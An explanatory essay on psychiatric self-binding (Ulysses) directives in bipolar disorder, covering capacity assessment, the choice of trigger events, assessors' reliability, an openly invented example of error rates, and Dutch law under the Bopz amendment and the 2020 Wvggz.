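# Psychiatric self-binding directives: who declares the crisis, whether earlier consent overrides refusal, and what follows for AI risk thresholds

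## What a psychiatric self-binding directive is

A self-binding directive is a document in which a person with a recurring mental illness consents in advance to compulsory treatment under stated conditions, even if they refuse it at the time. Many writers call it a Ulysses contract. The usual candidates are people with bipolar disorder, whose periods of severe illness alternate with periods of recovery. The Netherlands has had a statute on such directives since 2008, but few other jurisdictions have one.

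*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a man, P, who wanted a self-binding directive. P was a 48-year-old former electrician living in England. Since early adulthood he had had manic episodes lasting a few months each, and he had been admitted to hospital about twenty times. Mania typically brings relentless energy, elation and a loss of inhibition and doubt, often with delusions. During one episode P lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. Between episodes he kept in close touch with his two grown-up children, and he and the people around him regarded him as entirely well.

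P complained that treatment came too late. His family recognised the first signs of an episode and often reported them to his clinical team, but he resisted treatment and seemed in control, so the team typically judged that he didn't yet meet the threshold for compulsory treatment. By the time he did, he had deteriorated badly. "They'll leave me on the street, to get worse and worse," he said. For three years he had repeatedly asked that clinicians detain and treat him as soon as an episode began, "even if I seem to still have some control". He wanted them to use Section 3 of the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows detention for up to six months initially, although he had been through it before and hated it. He also listed the signs that should prompt an assessment: fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. English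 law gave him no way to make these instructions binding.

### The definition, and what it leaves out

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles on the reasons for and against such documents. The definitions they found drew on four elements, usually more than one at a time:

- The directive is a type of advance decision-making document.
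- It contains a request for treatment in a future mental health crisis.
- It instructs clinicians to override refusals in that crisis and to arrange involuntary treatment.
- The person cannot revoke it in the situation for which they wrote it.

P's request clearly has the first three. The fourth has to come from the law, and without it the other three achieve little, because P expects to object on the day.

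*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) defines a self-binding directive more briefly, as a psychiatric advance directive with a clause consenting to involuntary admission and treatment "under specified conditions". Those conditions are the trigger condition, the state of affairs that brings the directive into force by its own terms. The certifier is the person or body whose finding brings it into force. The override is acting on the earlier consent despite the present refusal.

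Several better-known arrangements, such as an advance refusal of treatment, look similar but would not have helped P. In England, a person with capacity can refuse a treatment in advance, and the refusal applies once they lose capacity, although mental health law can override it. Clinicians comply with such a refusal by withholding treatment, but P wants them to intervene.

He could also write down his wishes. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people who lack capacity in England and Wales, whoever decides in a person's best interests must consider any relevant written statement the person made while capable, but need not follow it. Gergel and Owen point out that such a statement could not authorise the compulsory treatment P has in mind. A joint crisis plan, which a patient and a treatment team draw up and sign together, could not authorise it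 either. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study with stakeholders and researchers in Germany, treats the self-binding directive as equally collaborative but distinguishes it from the crisis plan because it gives advance consent to involuntary care and cannot be revoked in the foreseen circumstances.

Appointing a proxy comes closer to a self-binding directive. Through a lasting power of attorney, P could choose someone to make decisions about his welfare, with authority that begins only when he lacks capacity or the proxy reasonably believes that he does. But the proxy makes a new decision at the time, whereas a directive applies one P has already made. Once treatment involves coercion or detention, English mental health law applies instead and gives the proxy no formal role. Gergel and Owen also have a practical worry that the patient's manic thinking may focus on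 the proxy during an episode.

Ordinary compulsory admission does override refusal, but its authority comes from statute and never requires the patient's consent. The legislature also sets the threshold for admission, often by reference to risk. According to Scholten and colleagues, people who show early warning signs typically do not yet meet the legal criteria for involuntary admission. A directive would make a difference in the period after the first signs appear but before those criteria are met, which is when P lost his furniture.

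### Decision-making capacity

Most arguments about overriding a refusal depend on decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, appreciate and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to express a choice. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, "at the material time", an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary, leaves them unable to make the decision. They are unable to make it if they cannot understand the information, cannot retain it, cannot use or weigh it, or cannot communicate a decision. The law presumes capacity unless someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities. An unwise choice is not enough proof, so P giving away his possessions would not by itself show that he lacks capacity.

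American law has a very similar list but names appreciation separately. Appreciation is the ability to apply what one understands to oneself. A person may understand what mania is and what the drugs do, and still be certain that none of it concerns them. P described this from experience, saying that during an episode "you think that you are well" and believe everyone else has the diagnosis wrong.

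Clinical evidence supports judging capacity "in relation to a matter". In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018) interviewed 84 inpatients in London with schizophrenia and related psychoses, three quarters of them formally detained, to assess their capacity to make two decisions. One was whether to join a research biobank, which would store biological samples and link them to medical data with no benefit to the participant. The other was whether to accept admission and treatment. 51% had capacity for the research decision, but only 31% had it for the treatment decision. Eighteen people had capacity only for the research decision, and three only for the treatment decision.

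The reasons for incapacity also differed. Lack of insight into their illness was most strongly associated with people's incapacity to decide about treatment, while disordered thinking and poor short-term memory were associated with incapacity to decide about research, which required them to take in new information. Spencer and colleagues excluded people with bipolar disorder, so their percentages can't be applied to mania. But in mania too, a finding that someone "has capacity" is incomplete unless it specifies the decision.

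*Capacity to Consent in Healthcare* (Morena, Lippi and colleagues, 2024) describes capacity as "specific and dynamic" and holds that an assessment covers one decision at one moment, with repeat assessments where consent has to last. Capacity can change greatly in bipolar disorder. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment, and report that people often regain it in about a month. They distinguish this loss and recovery of capacity from shifts of mood and opinion within an episode. A manic patient may reason coherently for a while, even with some insight, while still in the episode.

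This pattern makes bipolar disorder an unusually good fit for advance consent. English-style advance decisions developed around the end of life, dementia and brain injury, where the person who wrote the document can generally no longer comment on it by the time it is used. Someone with bipolar disorder recovers between episodes, knows from experience what it is like to be well and ill, and can revise the document in light of the last episode.

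The 97% figure deserves some caution because it describes people whose illness had already put them in hospital, and P wants clinicians to act well before that. Gergel and Owen say that onset is usually gradual and that it can be hard to pinpoint when someone loses capacity. It is also unclear which ability goes first. Gergel and Owen associate incapacity in mania with lost insight and appreciation. But Morena and colleagues describe a study in which inpatients with mania or its milder form, hypomania, did worse than outpatients at understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice, but not at appreciation. They consider the evidence on bipolar disorder limited and conflicting. Two competent assessors could therefore look for different deficits in the same patient.

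Self-binding directives can also be either capacity-sensitive or capacity-insensitive. A capacity-sensitive directive takes effect only if the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. A capacity-insensitive one applies whether or not they have lost it, so it can override a refusal from someone who can still understand and weigh the options. Stephenson and colleagues found that many published definitions do not specify which kind is meant. This confuses the debate, because some arguments on each side apply to only one kind.

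Gergel and Owen favor the capacity-sensitive kind. In their proposal, when the warning signs appear, clinicians first offer the treatment that the directive describes. If the person refuses, assessors examine their capacity at once, using the signs and the history in the document as evidence. Compulsory treatment follows only if they find that the person lacks capacity, and anyone who still has capacity may revise or cancel the directive. Other writers have thought this defeats the purpose. Gergel and Owen quote one of them, Gallagher, who considers it essential to a Ulysses clause that it stays irrevocable even while the person who wrote it is technically competent.

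P's own request does not fit neatly into either of the two. If he still has capacity when he starts talking fast and planning a journey, a capacity-sensitive directive leaves him free to refuse, and he gets the delay he was trying to prevent. Gergel and Owen are relying on his list of signs to help assessors recognise the loss of capacity sooner than they do now. They may be right, but the hospital figures cannot confirm that assessors would detect it sooner.

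### Ulysses and the debate of the 1980s

The other name comes from Book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Spellecy's dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) defends the original arrangement as a protection of Ulysses' autonomy and plans, but accepts that the modern versions differ from it in ways that need further justification. One important difference is that the crew tie Ulysses up before the ship comes within earshot, so nobody has to judge when the song has taken hold of him, whereas P would be free until somebody decided that his episode had begun.

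*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces the promotion of such directives to the 1970s. The academic literature starts slightly later. The earliest article in the review by Stephenson and colleagues dates from 1981, and six more followed in the 1980s.

*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) briefly summarizes that early discussion. Culver and Gert discussed the contracts as a way of handling recurrent mania. Howell and colleagues answered the charge of paternalism by arguing that a clinician who refused to make such an agreement would be the one infringing the patient's liberty. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz proposed a "psychiatric will", which a person would write while competent and which would apply once they lost competence, so the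 idea of tying a directive to loss of capacity was there from early on.

Legal objections came almost as quickly. Rebecca Dresser published *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists*, a long analysis of what she called the voluntary commitment contract, and Macklin returned to the subject in 1987. Lundahl and colleagues draw on these critics to describe the problem of treating a first consent as absolutely binding on someone who now resists, when many legal systems have no clear basis for ranking a past wish above a present one. Clinicians also risked liability whether they followed the contract or ignored it.

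In 1982 the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, published a research case titled *Can a Subject Consent to a ‘Ulysses Contract’?*, which Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) summarises. J.S., a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia, took a drug that relieved his psychosis but caused tardive dyskinesia, a progressive disorder of uncontrollable movements. He signed consent forms for an experimental programme that might reduce the side effect. The first step was to stop all his medication. He became psychotic again off the drug and refused the experimental treatment.

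### Two separate questions

Hardly anyone could dispute that J.S.'s psychosis had returned after the programme itself took him off the drug that controlled it. The open question was whether his signature counted for more than his refusal. P had nearly the opposite problem. When well, he insisted that his earlier wish should prevail, but at the start of each episode the people with the power to intervene did not think it was time to do so.

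A self-binding directive raises two questions. Who establishes that the trigger condition is met, and how? Once it is met, may the earlier consent override the present refusal?

Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that allowed six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner, buying presents and neglecting self-care. Suppose that she has bought a pile of presents and asked people to dinner, and that she refuses to go into hospital. Her psychiatrist rightly counts two signs, and this meets the directive's condition, but she may still understand exactly what the hospital is offering and have weighed it. Someone who believes that a capable refusal always prevails will say that she must stay free, while someone who believes that last year's consent binds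 her will say that she can be detained, even if they agree on all the facts.

Suppose everyone accepts that the hospital may override her refusal once the signs are present and she has lost capacity. In December, she is shopping and entertaining like her neighbours, and a doctor who has never met her mistakes this for a relapse and her annoyance for incapacity. This is a false trigger, which means the directive takes effect when its condition is not met. She loses up to six weeks of liberty under a rule she agreed with. A missed trigger occurs if she really is ill but conceals it well for half an hour, so the doctor sends her home and the override rule, though sound, does not help her.

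The questions are connected in one respect, because the conditions for overriding refusal determine what the certifier must establish. Under a capacity-insensitive directive, the certifier only has to find the listed signs. If override is acceptable only after the person has lost capacity, the certifier must also establish that loss, which is harder. Scholten and colleagues report that it can be difficult to tell at this stage of the illness whether the person still has capacity.

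## What event should set the directive off

A directive has to specify what the certifier should look for. It could name personal warning signs, the loss of decision-making capacity, or a legally defined risk of harm. It could also combine these, for instance by using the warning signs to prompt a capacity assessment.

Mania usually builds gradually, so choosing the event that triggers the directive is largely a matter of deciding how far an episode should go before anyone may intervene. Gergel and Owen describe a typical course in which the person's capacity to decide about treatment fades as symptoms worsen and returns with recovery.

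### Early and late triggers

Warning signs come first on this course, and they are the easiest trigger to observe. Nobody needs training to notice that P is talking fast or planning a journey, and acting at that point might save his furniture. But well people do many of the same things. Gergel and Owen criticize the Dutch directive on this ground, because it required only two signs out of eight. They argue that without a capacity assessment, it remains unclear whether the woman it applied to had lost the ability to decide about treatment.

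Loss of capacity comes later. If the assessment is right, a directive that takes effect only then does not override anyone who can still weigh the treatment on offer. But the loss is usually gradual, so two careful assessors might place it a week apart, and P could do himself a lot of damage in that time.

For someone like P, the legal risk of harm tends to come last. According to *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, laws on involuntary treatment typically focus on severe mental illness, the need for treatment or danger, and not on the person's ability to decide. Clinicians and courts already know how to apply such tests, and false triggers should be rarer once the danger is plain. However, to add anything to ordinary law, a directive of this kind would have to accept a smaller or more distant harm than English clinicians have required in P's case. (The Dutch criterion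 of serious harm includes a considerable risk of it.)

In *Capacity to consent to treatment in patients with acute mania*, Beckett and Chaplin (2006) assessed 50 hospital inpatients with mania and found that 14 of the 33 detained patients had capacity to decide about their medication. Five of the 17 voluntary patients did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a directive that waits until the risk is high enough for legal detention would sometimes override a capable refusal, even though it acts late.

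Gergel and Owen propose a combined trigger, in which the signs both prompt the capacity assessment and serve as evidence in it. In their view, this corrects a weakness in current practice, which relies too heavily on how someone behaves and what they say about treatment on the day. Early in an episode, a patient's beliefs may be coherent but quite unlike those they have held for years, so an assessor who looks only for coherence may wrongly find capacity. Gergel and colleagues, who surveyed people with bipolar disorder, likewise call for a more personalised understanding of decision-making capacity.

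This seems right, but it risks treating every real change of mind as a symptom. P's list includes "Bible-bashing", so if he became religious while well, his new faith would count as a symptom until he revised the list.

### How well assessors detect lost capacity

In a study of consecutive admissions to three psychiatric wards in London, 97% of people admitted with mania had impaired capacity (95% confidence interval 86% to 100%), according to Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024) in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*. This makes loss of capacity look easy to establish.

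In *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients*, Owen, David and colleagues (2009) analysed the 200 patients in that study who completed a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The assessor explains the patient's illness, the recommended treatment and the alternative, with the risks and benefits of each, then asks questions that test each ability that makes up capacity. Of the 23 patients with mania who took part, 22 lacked capacity.

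Beckett and Chaplin found a much lower figure, with 62% of their patients lacking capacity. Some of the gap probably comes from their methods. When patients were too ill to consent to the research, Beckett and Chaplin approached them again after they had improved. They also dropped the separate test of appreciation, meaning whether patients believed that the information applied to them, because the new Mental Capacity Act did not list it. One of their questions about understanding still touched on appreciation, the loss of which is one of the deficits that Gergel and Owen associate with incapacity in mania. On the other hand, Beckett and Chaplin left out the patients with the mildest symptoms, which should have raised the share without capacity.

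The choice of criterion can make an even larger difference. Marcó-García and colleagues describe one sample of 215 psychiatric inpatients in which 1.9% lacked capacity by a very strict cut-off on the MacArthur interview and 34.9% lacked it by Irish legal criteria. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the interview's manual gives no definite threshold for incapacity. The 97% therefore depends partly on the cut-off the researchers chose.

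Insight looks like a promising shortcut for judging capacity. Owen and colleagues interviewed patients with bipolar disorder and found that scores on an insight scale almost perfectly separated those with capacity from those without. The area under the curve was 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with capacity would have a higher insight score than a randomly chosen patient without it 99% of the time. Scores on non-verbal reasoning puzzles did not separate the groups, so a certifier should not give too much weight to how cleverly a patient argues.

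But this result comes from only 29 patients. Six had capacity, and five of those six were in hospital with depression, not mania. So the scale mostly distinguished manic inpatients from depressed ones, whereas a certifier needs to distinguish people in early mania who can still decide from those who can't.

Using insight this way is also circular. Part of the scale assesses whether patients can recognise their symptoms as symptoms, so the interviewer must first decide which of their thoughts and actions are symptoms. Owen and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only as good as that judgement. On a ward this may cause little trouble. P, when manic, can believe that he has read every book ever written, and few clinicians would hesitate to call that a symptom. But when the evidence is a dinner party and some presents, the dispute is about whether these are symptoms at all, and if the woman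 is well, she shows good insight by denying that she is ill.

Assessors agree when they use a structured method. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, by Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), two interviewers separately saw each of 55 newly admitted patients, one to seven days apart. They reached the same verdict on capacity in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only seven of the patients had bipolar disorder. Marcó-García and colleagues list ten later studies, most of which report agreement at least as high, though these mainly compared scores on the same interview or scale.

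Agreement was weaker outside the structured interview, with a kappa of 0.51 when the interviewers asked a member of each patient's ward team, usually a nurse, whether the patient had capacity. Many of the clinicians who would have to act on a directive may also be unfamiliar with formal assessment. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, which covers the years around the introduction of the Mental Capacity Act, found a documented capacity assessment for fewer than 10% of inpatients.

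Cairns and colleagues also gave transcripts of the interviews to four senior clinicians. When the clinicians had only the transcript, their average agreement with the interviewer was 0.60. Agreement rose to 0.84 for a later set of transcripts, which came with a summary of about 200 words covering the reason for admission, past contact with psychiatric services and risks. Practice on the earlier set may account for some of the rise, but the result still supports Gergel and Owen's plan to give assessors the patient's history, which a good directive would describe in more detail than these summaries did. Better agreement does not guarantee more correct verdicts, because clinicians who read the same history can all make the same mistake. Cairns and colleagues could not check whether the verdicts were correct, since there is no gold standard for capacity.

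Most of the disagreements the raters discussed were about reasoning and appreciation. The more lenient raters took even temporary insight as a sign that the patient could, at some level, appreciate their situation, while the stricter ones thought any significant fluctuation meant impaired capacity. P falls between the two, because he says he often knows "subconsciously" that he is unwell, even when he won't admit it.

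The raters also suspected that they had been more inclined to judge that patients had capacity if they agreed to treatment. A self-binding directive matters only when the person refuses treatment, so the same bias would make assessors more inclined to judge that the person lacks capacity.

### The first days of an episode

All of these studies began after people had reached hospital. NEJM Clinician, summarising the study behind the 97% figure, reports that the researchers assessed capacity within eight days of admission, with a median of two days. But the certifier of an early directive needs to know how many people have already lost capacity when their warning signs first appear. If 97 out of 100 people lack capacity on the ward, it could be that nearly all of them had lost it when the first signs appeared, or that none had.

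Some indirect evidence suggests that capacity is more common early in an episode, when symptoms are milder. In Beckett and Chaplin's sample, each extra point on a scale of manic symptoms cut the odds of having capacity by about a third. But the estimate is imprecise, and everyone in the sample scored as clearly manic, so the pattern may not hold for the first few signs.

At the opposite end of the range, Morena and colleagues describe a study in which Palmer and colleagues tested outpatients with bipolar disorder who had very few current symptoms. It found no significant correlation between manic symptoms and any of the abilities that make up capacity. We can't learn much from either sample about people moving from one state to the other. Some of them may never lose capacity, as Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) note about people with bipolar disorder in general in *Why have I not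 been told about this?*

How quickly P loses capacity also matters, and descriptions differ. Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2020), in *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, refer to a pattern of rapid loss and then recovery, whereas Gergel and Owen describe onset as usually gradual. Waiting for P to lose capacity does him very little harm if the loss takes a weekend, but if it takes three weeks, a capacity-sensitive directive leaves him free to ruin himself for most of that time. Gergel and Owen want assessment tools designed for mania and for the milder states before and after it. Until researchers have followed people through the onset of an episode, it is hard to say how much earlier a capacity-sensitive directive would allow intervention than ordinary law does.

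### Can anyone predict escalation?

Early intervention also assumes that the signs will lead to something worse. Of the 50 articles that Stephenson and colleagues reviewed, two, both by Rebecca Dresser, object that nobody can predict escalation accurately, so directives may lead to unnecessary admissions. Eighteen discuss the difficulty of assessing capacity. The prediction objection still seems serious, and its low count may show only that few people have pursued it.

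The objection covers two mistakes. A woman may be buying presents because it is December, or she may have the beginnings of an episode that would have died down without treatment. Clinicians have some chance of discovering the first mistake soon after admission, but the second is almost impossible to discover, because if she stays calm in hospital, the treatment may have worked or there may have been nothing to prevent. A clinic that acted on every warning sign would therefore record many apparent successes whether or not its treatment had prevented anything.

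One reply is that the prediction comes from the patient's own past. P has had about twenty admissions, so he doesn't need to rely on averages for people with his diagnosis. That helps, but memory is a poor guide to false alarms. P has much more reason to remember talking fast before a disaster than talking fast in weeks when nothing happened. Gergel and Owen don't report how often his signs appear without an episode. A diary kept during well periods would provide some of this information.

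Another reply is to make the directive capacity-sensitive, as Stephenson and colleagues recommend. The grounds for intervening then include the patient's present loss of capacity as well as a forecast. If the assessor judges capacity correctly, this protects a woman who is well and can explain her shopping. The forecast still matters, because the reason for treating a patient early is to prevent later harm.

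Four articles in the review raise the related objection that a directive can't foresee everything that might happen in a future crisis. P's next episode might begin with silence and suspicion instead of fast speech. Or his circumstances might have changed so that the treatment he chose no longer suits him. Stephenson and colleagues suggest templates that prompt for the relevant content, which would at least catch some omissions. Gergel and Owen would let clinicians depart from the recommended treatment if new clinical information justifies it, and the person can revise the document after each episode.

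Leaving a sign off the list is also less dangerous than failing to foresee an innocent explanation for one. If an episode begins in a way that P did not foresee, the directive stays out of force and ordinary mental health law still applies. He is then no worse off than he would be without it, unless his family and clinicians have come to rely on the list and stopped looking for other signs. But if nobody foresaw an innocent explanation, such as a daughter's wedding that calls for spending, travel and many dinner invitations, the directive can take effect when he is well. A longer list of signs makes this more likely.

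### An invented example

How much these errors matter depends on how often each can occur. The numbers below are invented because the studies above do not include real ones.

Suppose a woman has one manic episode a year and someone checks her for warning signs every week. The signs appear in time in 90% of her episodes, but also in 2% of the weeks when she is well. She has about 50 well weeks a year, so she would average about one false trigger a year (50 × 0.02) and 0.9 true ones, which means slightly more than half of the triggers would be false.

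A capacity assessment by someone else could serve as a second check. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 10% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's, true triggers fall to 0.81 a year (0.9 × 0.9) and false ones to 0.1. About 89% of triggers are then correct (0.81 out of 0.91), but the directive misses 19% of episodes instead of 10%.

The table gives the expected numbers over ten years that include ten episodes and about 500 well weeks. The last two rows do not assume independence.

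| Trigger | True triggers | False triggers | Missed episodes | Share of triggers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs alone | 9 | 10 | 1 | 47% |
| Signs and an independent capacity assessment | 8.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 89% |
| Signs and an assessment that lets through half of the false alarms | 8.1 | 5 | 1.9 | 62% |
| Signs and an assessment that repeats every error of the first check | 9 | 10 | 1 | 47% |

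If the errors are independent, the assessment prevents nine false triggers in ten years but also blocks about one true one. For most people that would be a good trade. A false trigger could mean weeks of detention while well, whereas blocking a true one leaves the woman under the ordinary law, as if she had no directive. Someone who has lost a marriage or a house to past episodes might weigh this differently and could reasonably ask for a looser test.

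The same list of signs is much less trustworthy for someone who is rarely ill. If she had an episode only every three years, she would have about three false alarms for each episode, and the signs alone would be right about 23% of the time. Adding the independent assessment would raise that to about 73%.

The number of signs required also matters a lot. Suppose that each of eight signs appears in 5% of well weeks, independently of the others. Two or more would coincide in 5.7% of well weeks, or nearly three times a year, and three or more in only 0.6%, or about once in three and a half years. But waiting for another sign takes time, and ordinary signs are not independent. For example, presents and dinner invitations tend to come in the same week of December.

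The capacity assessment has a similar problem. Its errors are unlikely to be independent if the assessor hears the same story from the same worried relative and reads the same list of signs. Gergel and Owen's proposal builds in some of this overlap by requiring assessors to use the signs as evidence of incapacity. In the extreme case, the assessor just repeats the first judgement, and the directive works exactly as it would with the signs alone but appears to have a safeguard. Withholding the history would make the assessment more independent, but Cairns and colleagues' results suggest that assessors would then agree less. It might be better to give the assessor the history and also require them to look for new evidence, such as how the woman explains the spending and whether anyone outside the family can confirm it.

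The checks and the capacity assessment also delay the directive. Weekly checks find the signs an average of three and a half days after they appear. If the assessment takes another five days to arrange, the directive comes into force, on average, eight and a half days after the signs began. If the woman starts giving away her possessions a week after the first sign, that is too late to stop her, although the case still appears in the table as a true trigger. Daily checks would shorten the wait, but if each one had the same 2% error rate, false alarms would rise from one a year to about seven.

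## How Dutch law decides that the event has occurred

Dutch law divides the certifier's job among several people. A clinician who knows the patient reports that the circumstances in the directive have arisen, an independent psychiatrist examines the patient, a public prosecutor applies to a court, and a judge decides. When the first rules took effect in 2008, a directive could lead to compulsory admission even if the patient's illness was not causing any danger. Since 2020, there must also be serious harm or a considerable risk of it.

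### The rules of 2008

The Netherlands first provided for directives through a 2006 amendment to its compulsory admissions act, the Bopz (*Wet van 20 november 2006 tot wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen*; Staatsblad, 2006). The amendment allowed people aged 16 or over to commit themselves in advance to admission and treatment in a psychiatric hospital, if they had the capacity to make that decision when they signed.

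The person wrote the directive with a psychiatrist from the hospital that would admit them. It set out the circumstances for admission, the treatment, and how long the treatment would last, up to six weeks. Another psychiatrist, who had recently examined the person but was not treating them, had to confirm that the person understood the directive and its consequences, and that the planned treatment could restore their ability to judge their own interests. The directive expired after a year unless the person renewed it.

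When the circumstances described in the directive arose, the treating psychiatrist or anyone the person had chosen to receive a copy could ask the prosecutor to apply to the court. The request had to include a statement from a psychiatrist outside the treatment team that those circumstances existed. The prosecutor had to apply unless the request was plainly unfounded, and the judge had five days to decide. The judge could authorise admission only if the circumstances existed and the person was unwilling to be admitted.

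These rules would have suited P well because nobody would have had to wait for him to become dangerous. His family could have approached the prosecutor, although they would still have needed a psychiatrist to confirm the signs of an episode. If the hospital had then failed to give the treatment in the directive, P or the relative with the copy could have complained.

The judge did not have to find that the person had lost capacity, which is consistent with the Dutch directive that Gergel and Owen criticised. But the hospital had to discharge patients as soon as they could reasonably judge their own interests about treatment. Read literally, the amendment allowed a court to send the woman with the presents and dinner guests to hospital on the basis of two signs, but required the hospital to release her on arrival if she still had capacity.

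### Drawing up a directive under the 2020 Act

The Compulsory Mental Health Care Act (Wvggz) replaced the Bopz for people with mental disorders on 1 January 2020, while a separate act covers people with dementia or intellectual disabilities. Compulsory care no longer requires admission, so a directive can also provide for measures such as medication or supervision.

Article 4:1 sets out how to make a directive. *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel* (Internetconsultatie.nl), which the government prepared for a public consultation in 2025, prints the Act with its proposed changes merged in. The minimum age is still 16, and the person must be capable of "a reasonable appreciation of his interests" regarding care for the disorder. This is the Act's test of decision-making capacity. The person draws up the directive with their care manager, the professional responsible for their care. It must describe:

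- the circumstances in which the person must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm;
- the care that clinicians may give in those circumstances, including compulsory care, and the maximum duration of the compulsory care;
- the circumstances in which compulsory care ends;
- how long the directive remains valid;
- the relatives and friends to contact when the circumstances arise.

A care plan accompanies the directive. An independent doctor, or another expert in a category designated by the minister, must also state in writing whether the person has the capacity to make the directive. The person, the care manager and the medical director (the doctor in charge of compulsory care at the institution) then sign and date the directive. The medical director sends a certified copy to the prosecutor, among others. Changing or withdrawing the directive requires the same formalities.

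The independent statement should prevent many later arguments about whether the original consent was valid, but it does not help decide whether the person has since lost capacity. It may also be quite old by the time that question arises, because the Act sets no maximum period of validity for directives, which expired after a year under the 2008 rules.

The first item on the list matters most for P. He and his care manager would have to describe circumstances that call for compulsory care to prevent serious harm. He could no longer list fast speech and travel plans simply as signs that he wants treatment, so it would help to record what followed those signs in earlier episodes.

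### One activation, step by step

Suppose P lives in the Netherlands and has a directive. His care manager notices that he is talking fast and planning a journey, and P refuses treatment. The government confirms in *Memorie van toelichting* (Internetconsultatie.nl), its article-by-article explanation of its 2025 proposals, that current law still requires the full ordinary procedure for a care authorisation, although P and his care manager will have completed some of the steps when they wrote the directive. The table shows what each participant contributes.

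| Participant | What they assess | Whether they can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Care manager | Whether the circumstances in the directive have arisen | Can decline to raise the case, but others may still do so |
| Independent psychiatrist | P's current health, whether his disorder is leading to serious harm, and what care would remove that harm | Cannot stop it alone, but a negative finding allows the prosecutor to end the preparation |
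| Medical director | Whether the care plan satisfies the Act's principles and criteria | Can record objections, but passes the file to the prosecutor |
| Public prosecutor | Whether the case meets the criteria for compulsory care | Can refuse to file a petition, though the applicant can sometimes compel it |
| Judge | Whether the case meets those criteria, whether the directive's circumstances exist, and whether the care it allows can remove the harm | Can refuse the authorisation |

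The prosecutor formally starts the process, usually on an application from the medical director, another professional who cares for P, the municipality or the police. P's children are not among these applicants, but they can tell his care manager what they have seen or report it to the municipality, which has up to 14 days to investigate. If the municipality sees no need for compulsory care, certain close relatives can insist that it apply to the prosecutor anyway. This route is slower than the one the 2008 rules gave to a relative with a copy of the directive.

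Once preparation begins, the prosecutor sends the medical director the directive, P's history of compulsory care and any relevant police or court records. If P has no lawyer, the court arranges one. The medical director then finds a psychiatrist to examine P. This psychiatrist must work independently of the institution and must not have treated P for at least a year. Article 5:8, which governs the psychiatrist's statement, does not require a finding that the circumstances described in the directive exist, although the 2008 rules did.

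If the prosecutor decides not to file a petition, the applicant has 14 days to request one in writing. The prosecutor must then file it if the psychiatrist's statement shows that P needs compulsory care and the request gives adequate reasons. So a prosecutor who disagrees with the psychiatrist about P's need for care can delay the case but cannot permanently keep it from the judge.

At the hearing, the judge listens to P, if he is willing and able to speak, and to his lawyer. The table's three questions for the judge come from the general part of the government's explanation, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd* (Internetconsultatie.nl). The judge has three working days to answer them, compared with three weeks for an ordinary care authorisation.

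Those three days begin only when the court receives the petition. Before that, the prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide, counted from the written notice telling P that preparation has begun. If P receives the notice on Monday 1 March, the prosecutor has until Monday 29 March and the judge until Thursday 1 April. A case with a finished care plan should move faster. But P can ask for two weeks to draw up his own plan for avoiding compulsory care, which raises the prosecutor's limit to six weeks. The medical director can refuse this request if the threatened harm is too urgent to allow the delay, or if P has made such a plan before without success and little has changed.

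An authorisation needs nearly everyone to agree, so these checks can also block true cases, as the second check did in the earlier example. Suppose the care manager is right about P and each of the other four would independently recognise a true case 95% of the time. If any of the four could end the process, only about 81% of true cases would be authorised (0.95⁴).

In practice, their judgements are far from independent. The psychiatrist can consult the care manager and reads the same file, the medical director works from the psychiatrist's statement, and the prosecutor relies largely on the medical director's findings. As a result, fewer real crises are missed because the officials disagree, but much of the protection against a false trigger comes from the psychiatrist's examination. If the psychiatrist mistakes December shopping for mania, the officials who read the report afterwards are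 unlikely to notice.

### Early care and serious harm

The 2008 rules allowed early treatment by dropping the requirement of danger. Under the 2020 Act, however, a care authorisation based on a directive must meet the same criteria as any other.

Those criteria are in Article 3:3, which allows compulsory care only as a last resort, when behaviour resulting from a person's mental disorder leads to serious harm. Voluntary care must be impossible, and there must be no less burdensome alternative that would achieve the same result. Compulsory care must also be proportionate and likely to work.

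The Act defines serious harm broadly, which helps P. The term includes physical injury, serious financial damage, serious neglect and social ruin, and a considerable risk of any of these is enough. P has been admitted about twenty times, so a psychiatrist could reasonably conclude that fast speech and travel plans already put him at considerable risk.

But a psychiatrist could reach the same conclusion even if P had never written a directive, so the directive does not lower the legal threshold for compulsory care. It gives P a quicker court decision, settles the treatment in advance and provides evidence of what his early signs have led to before. That evidence might allow a psychiatrist who has never met him to recognise his talkativeness and holiday plans as the start of another episode.

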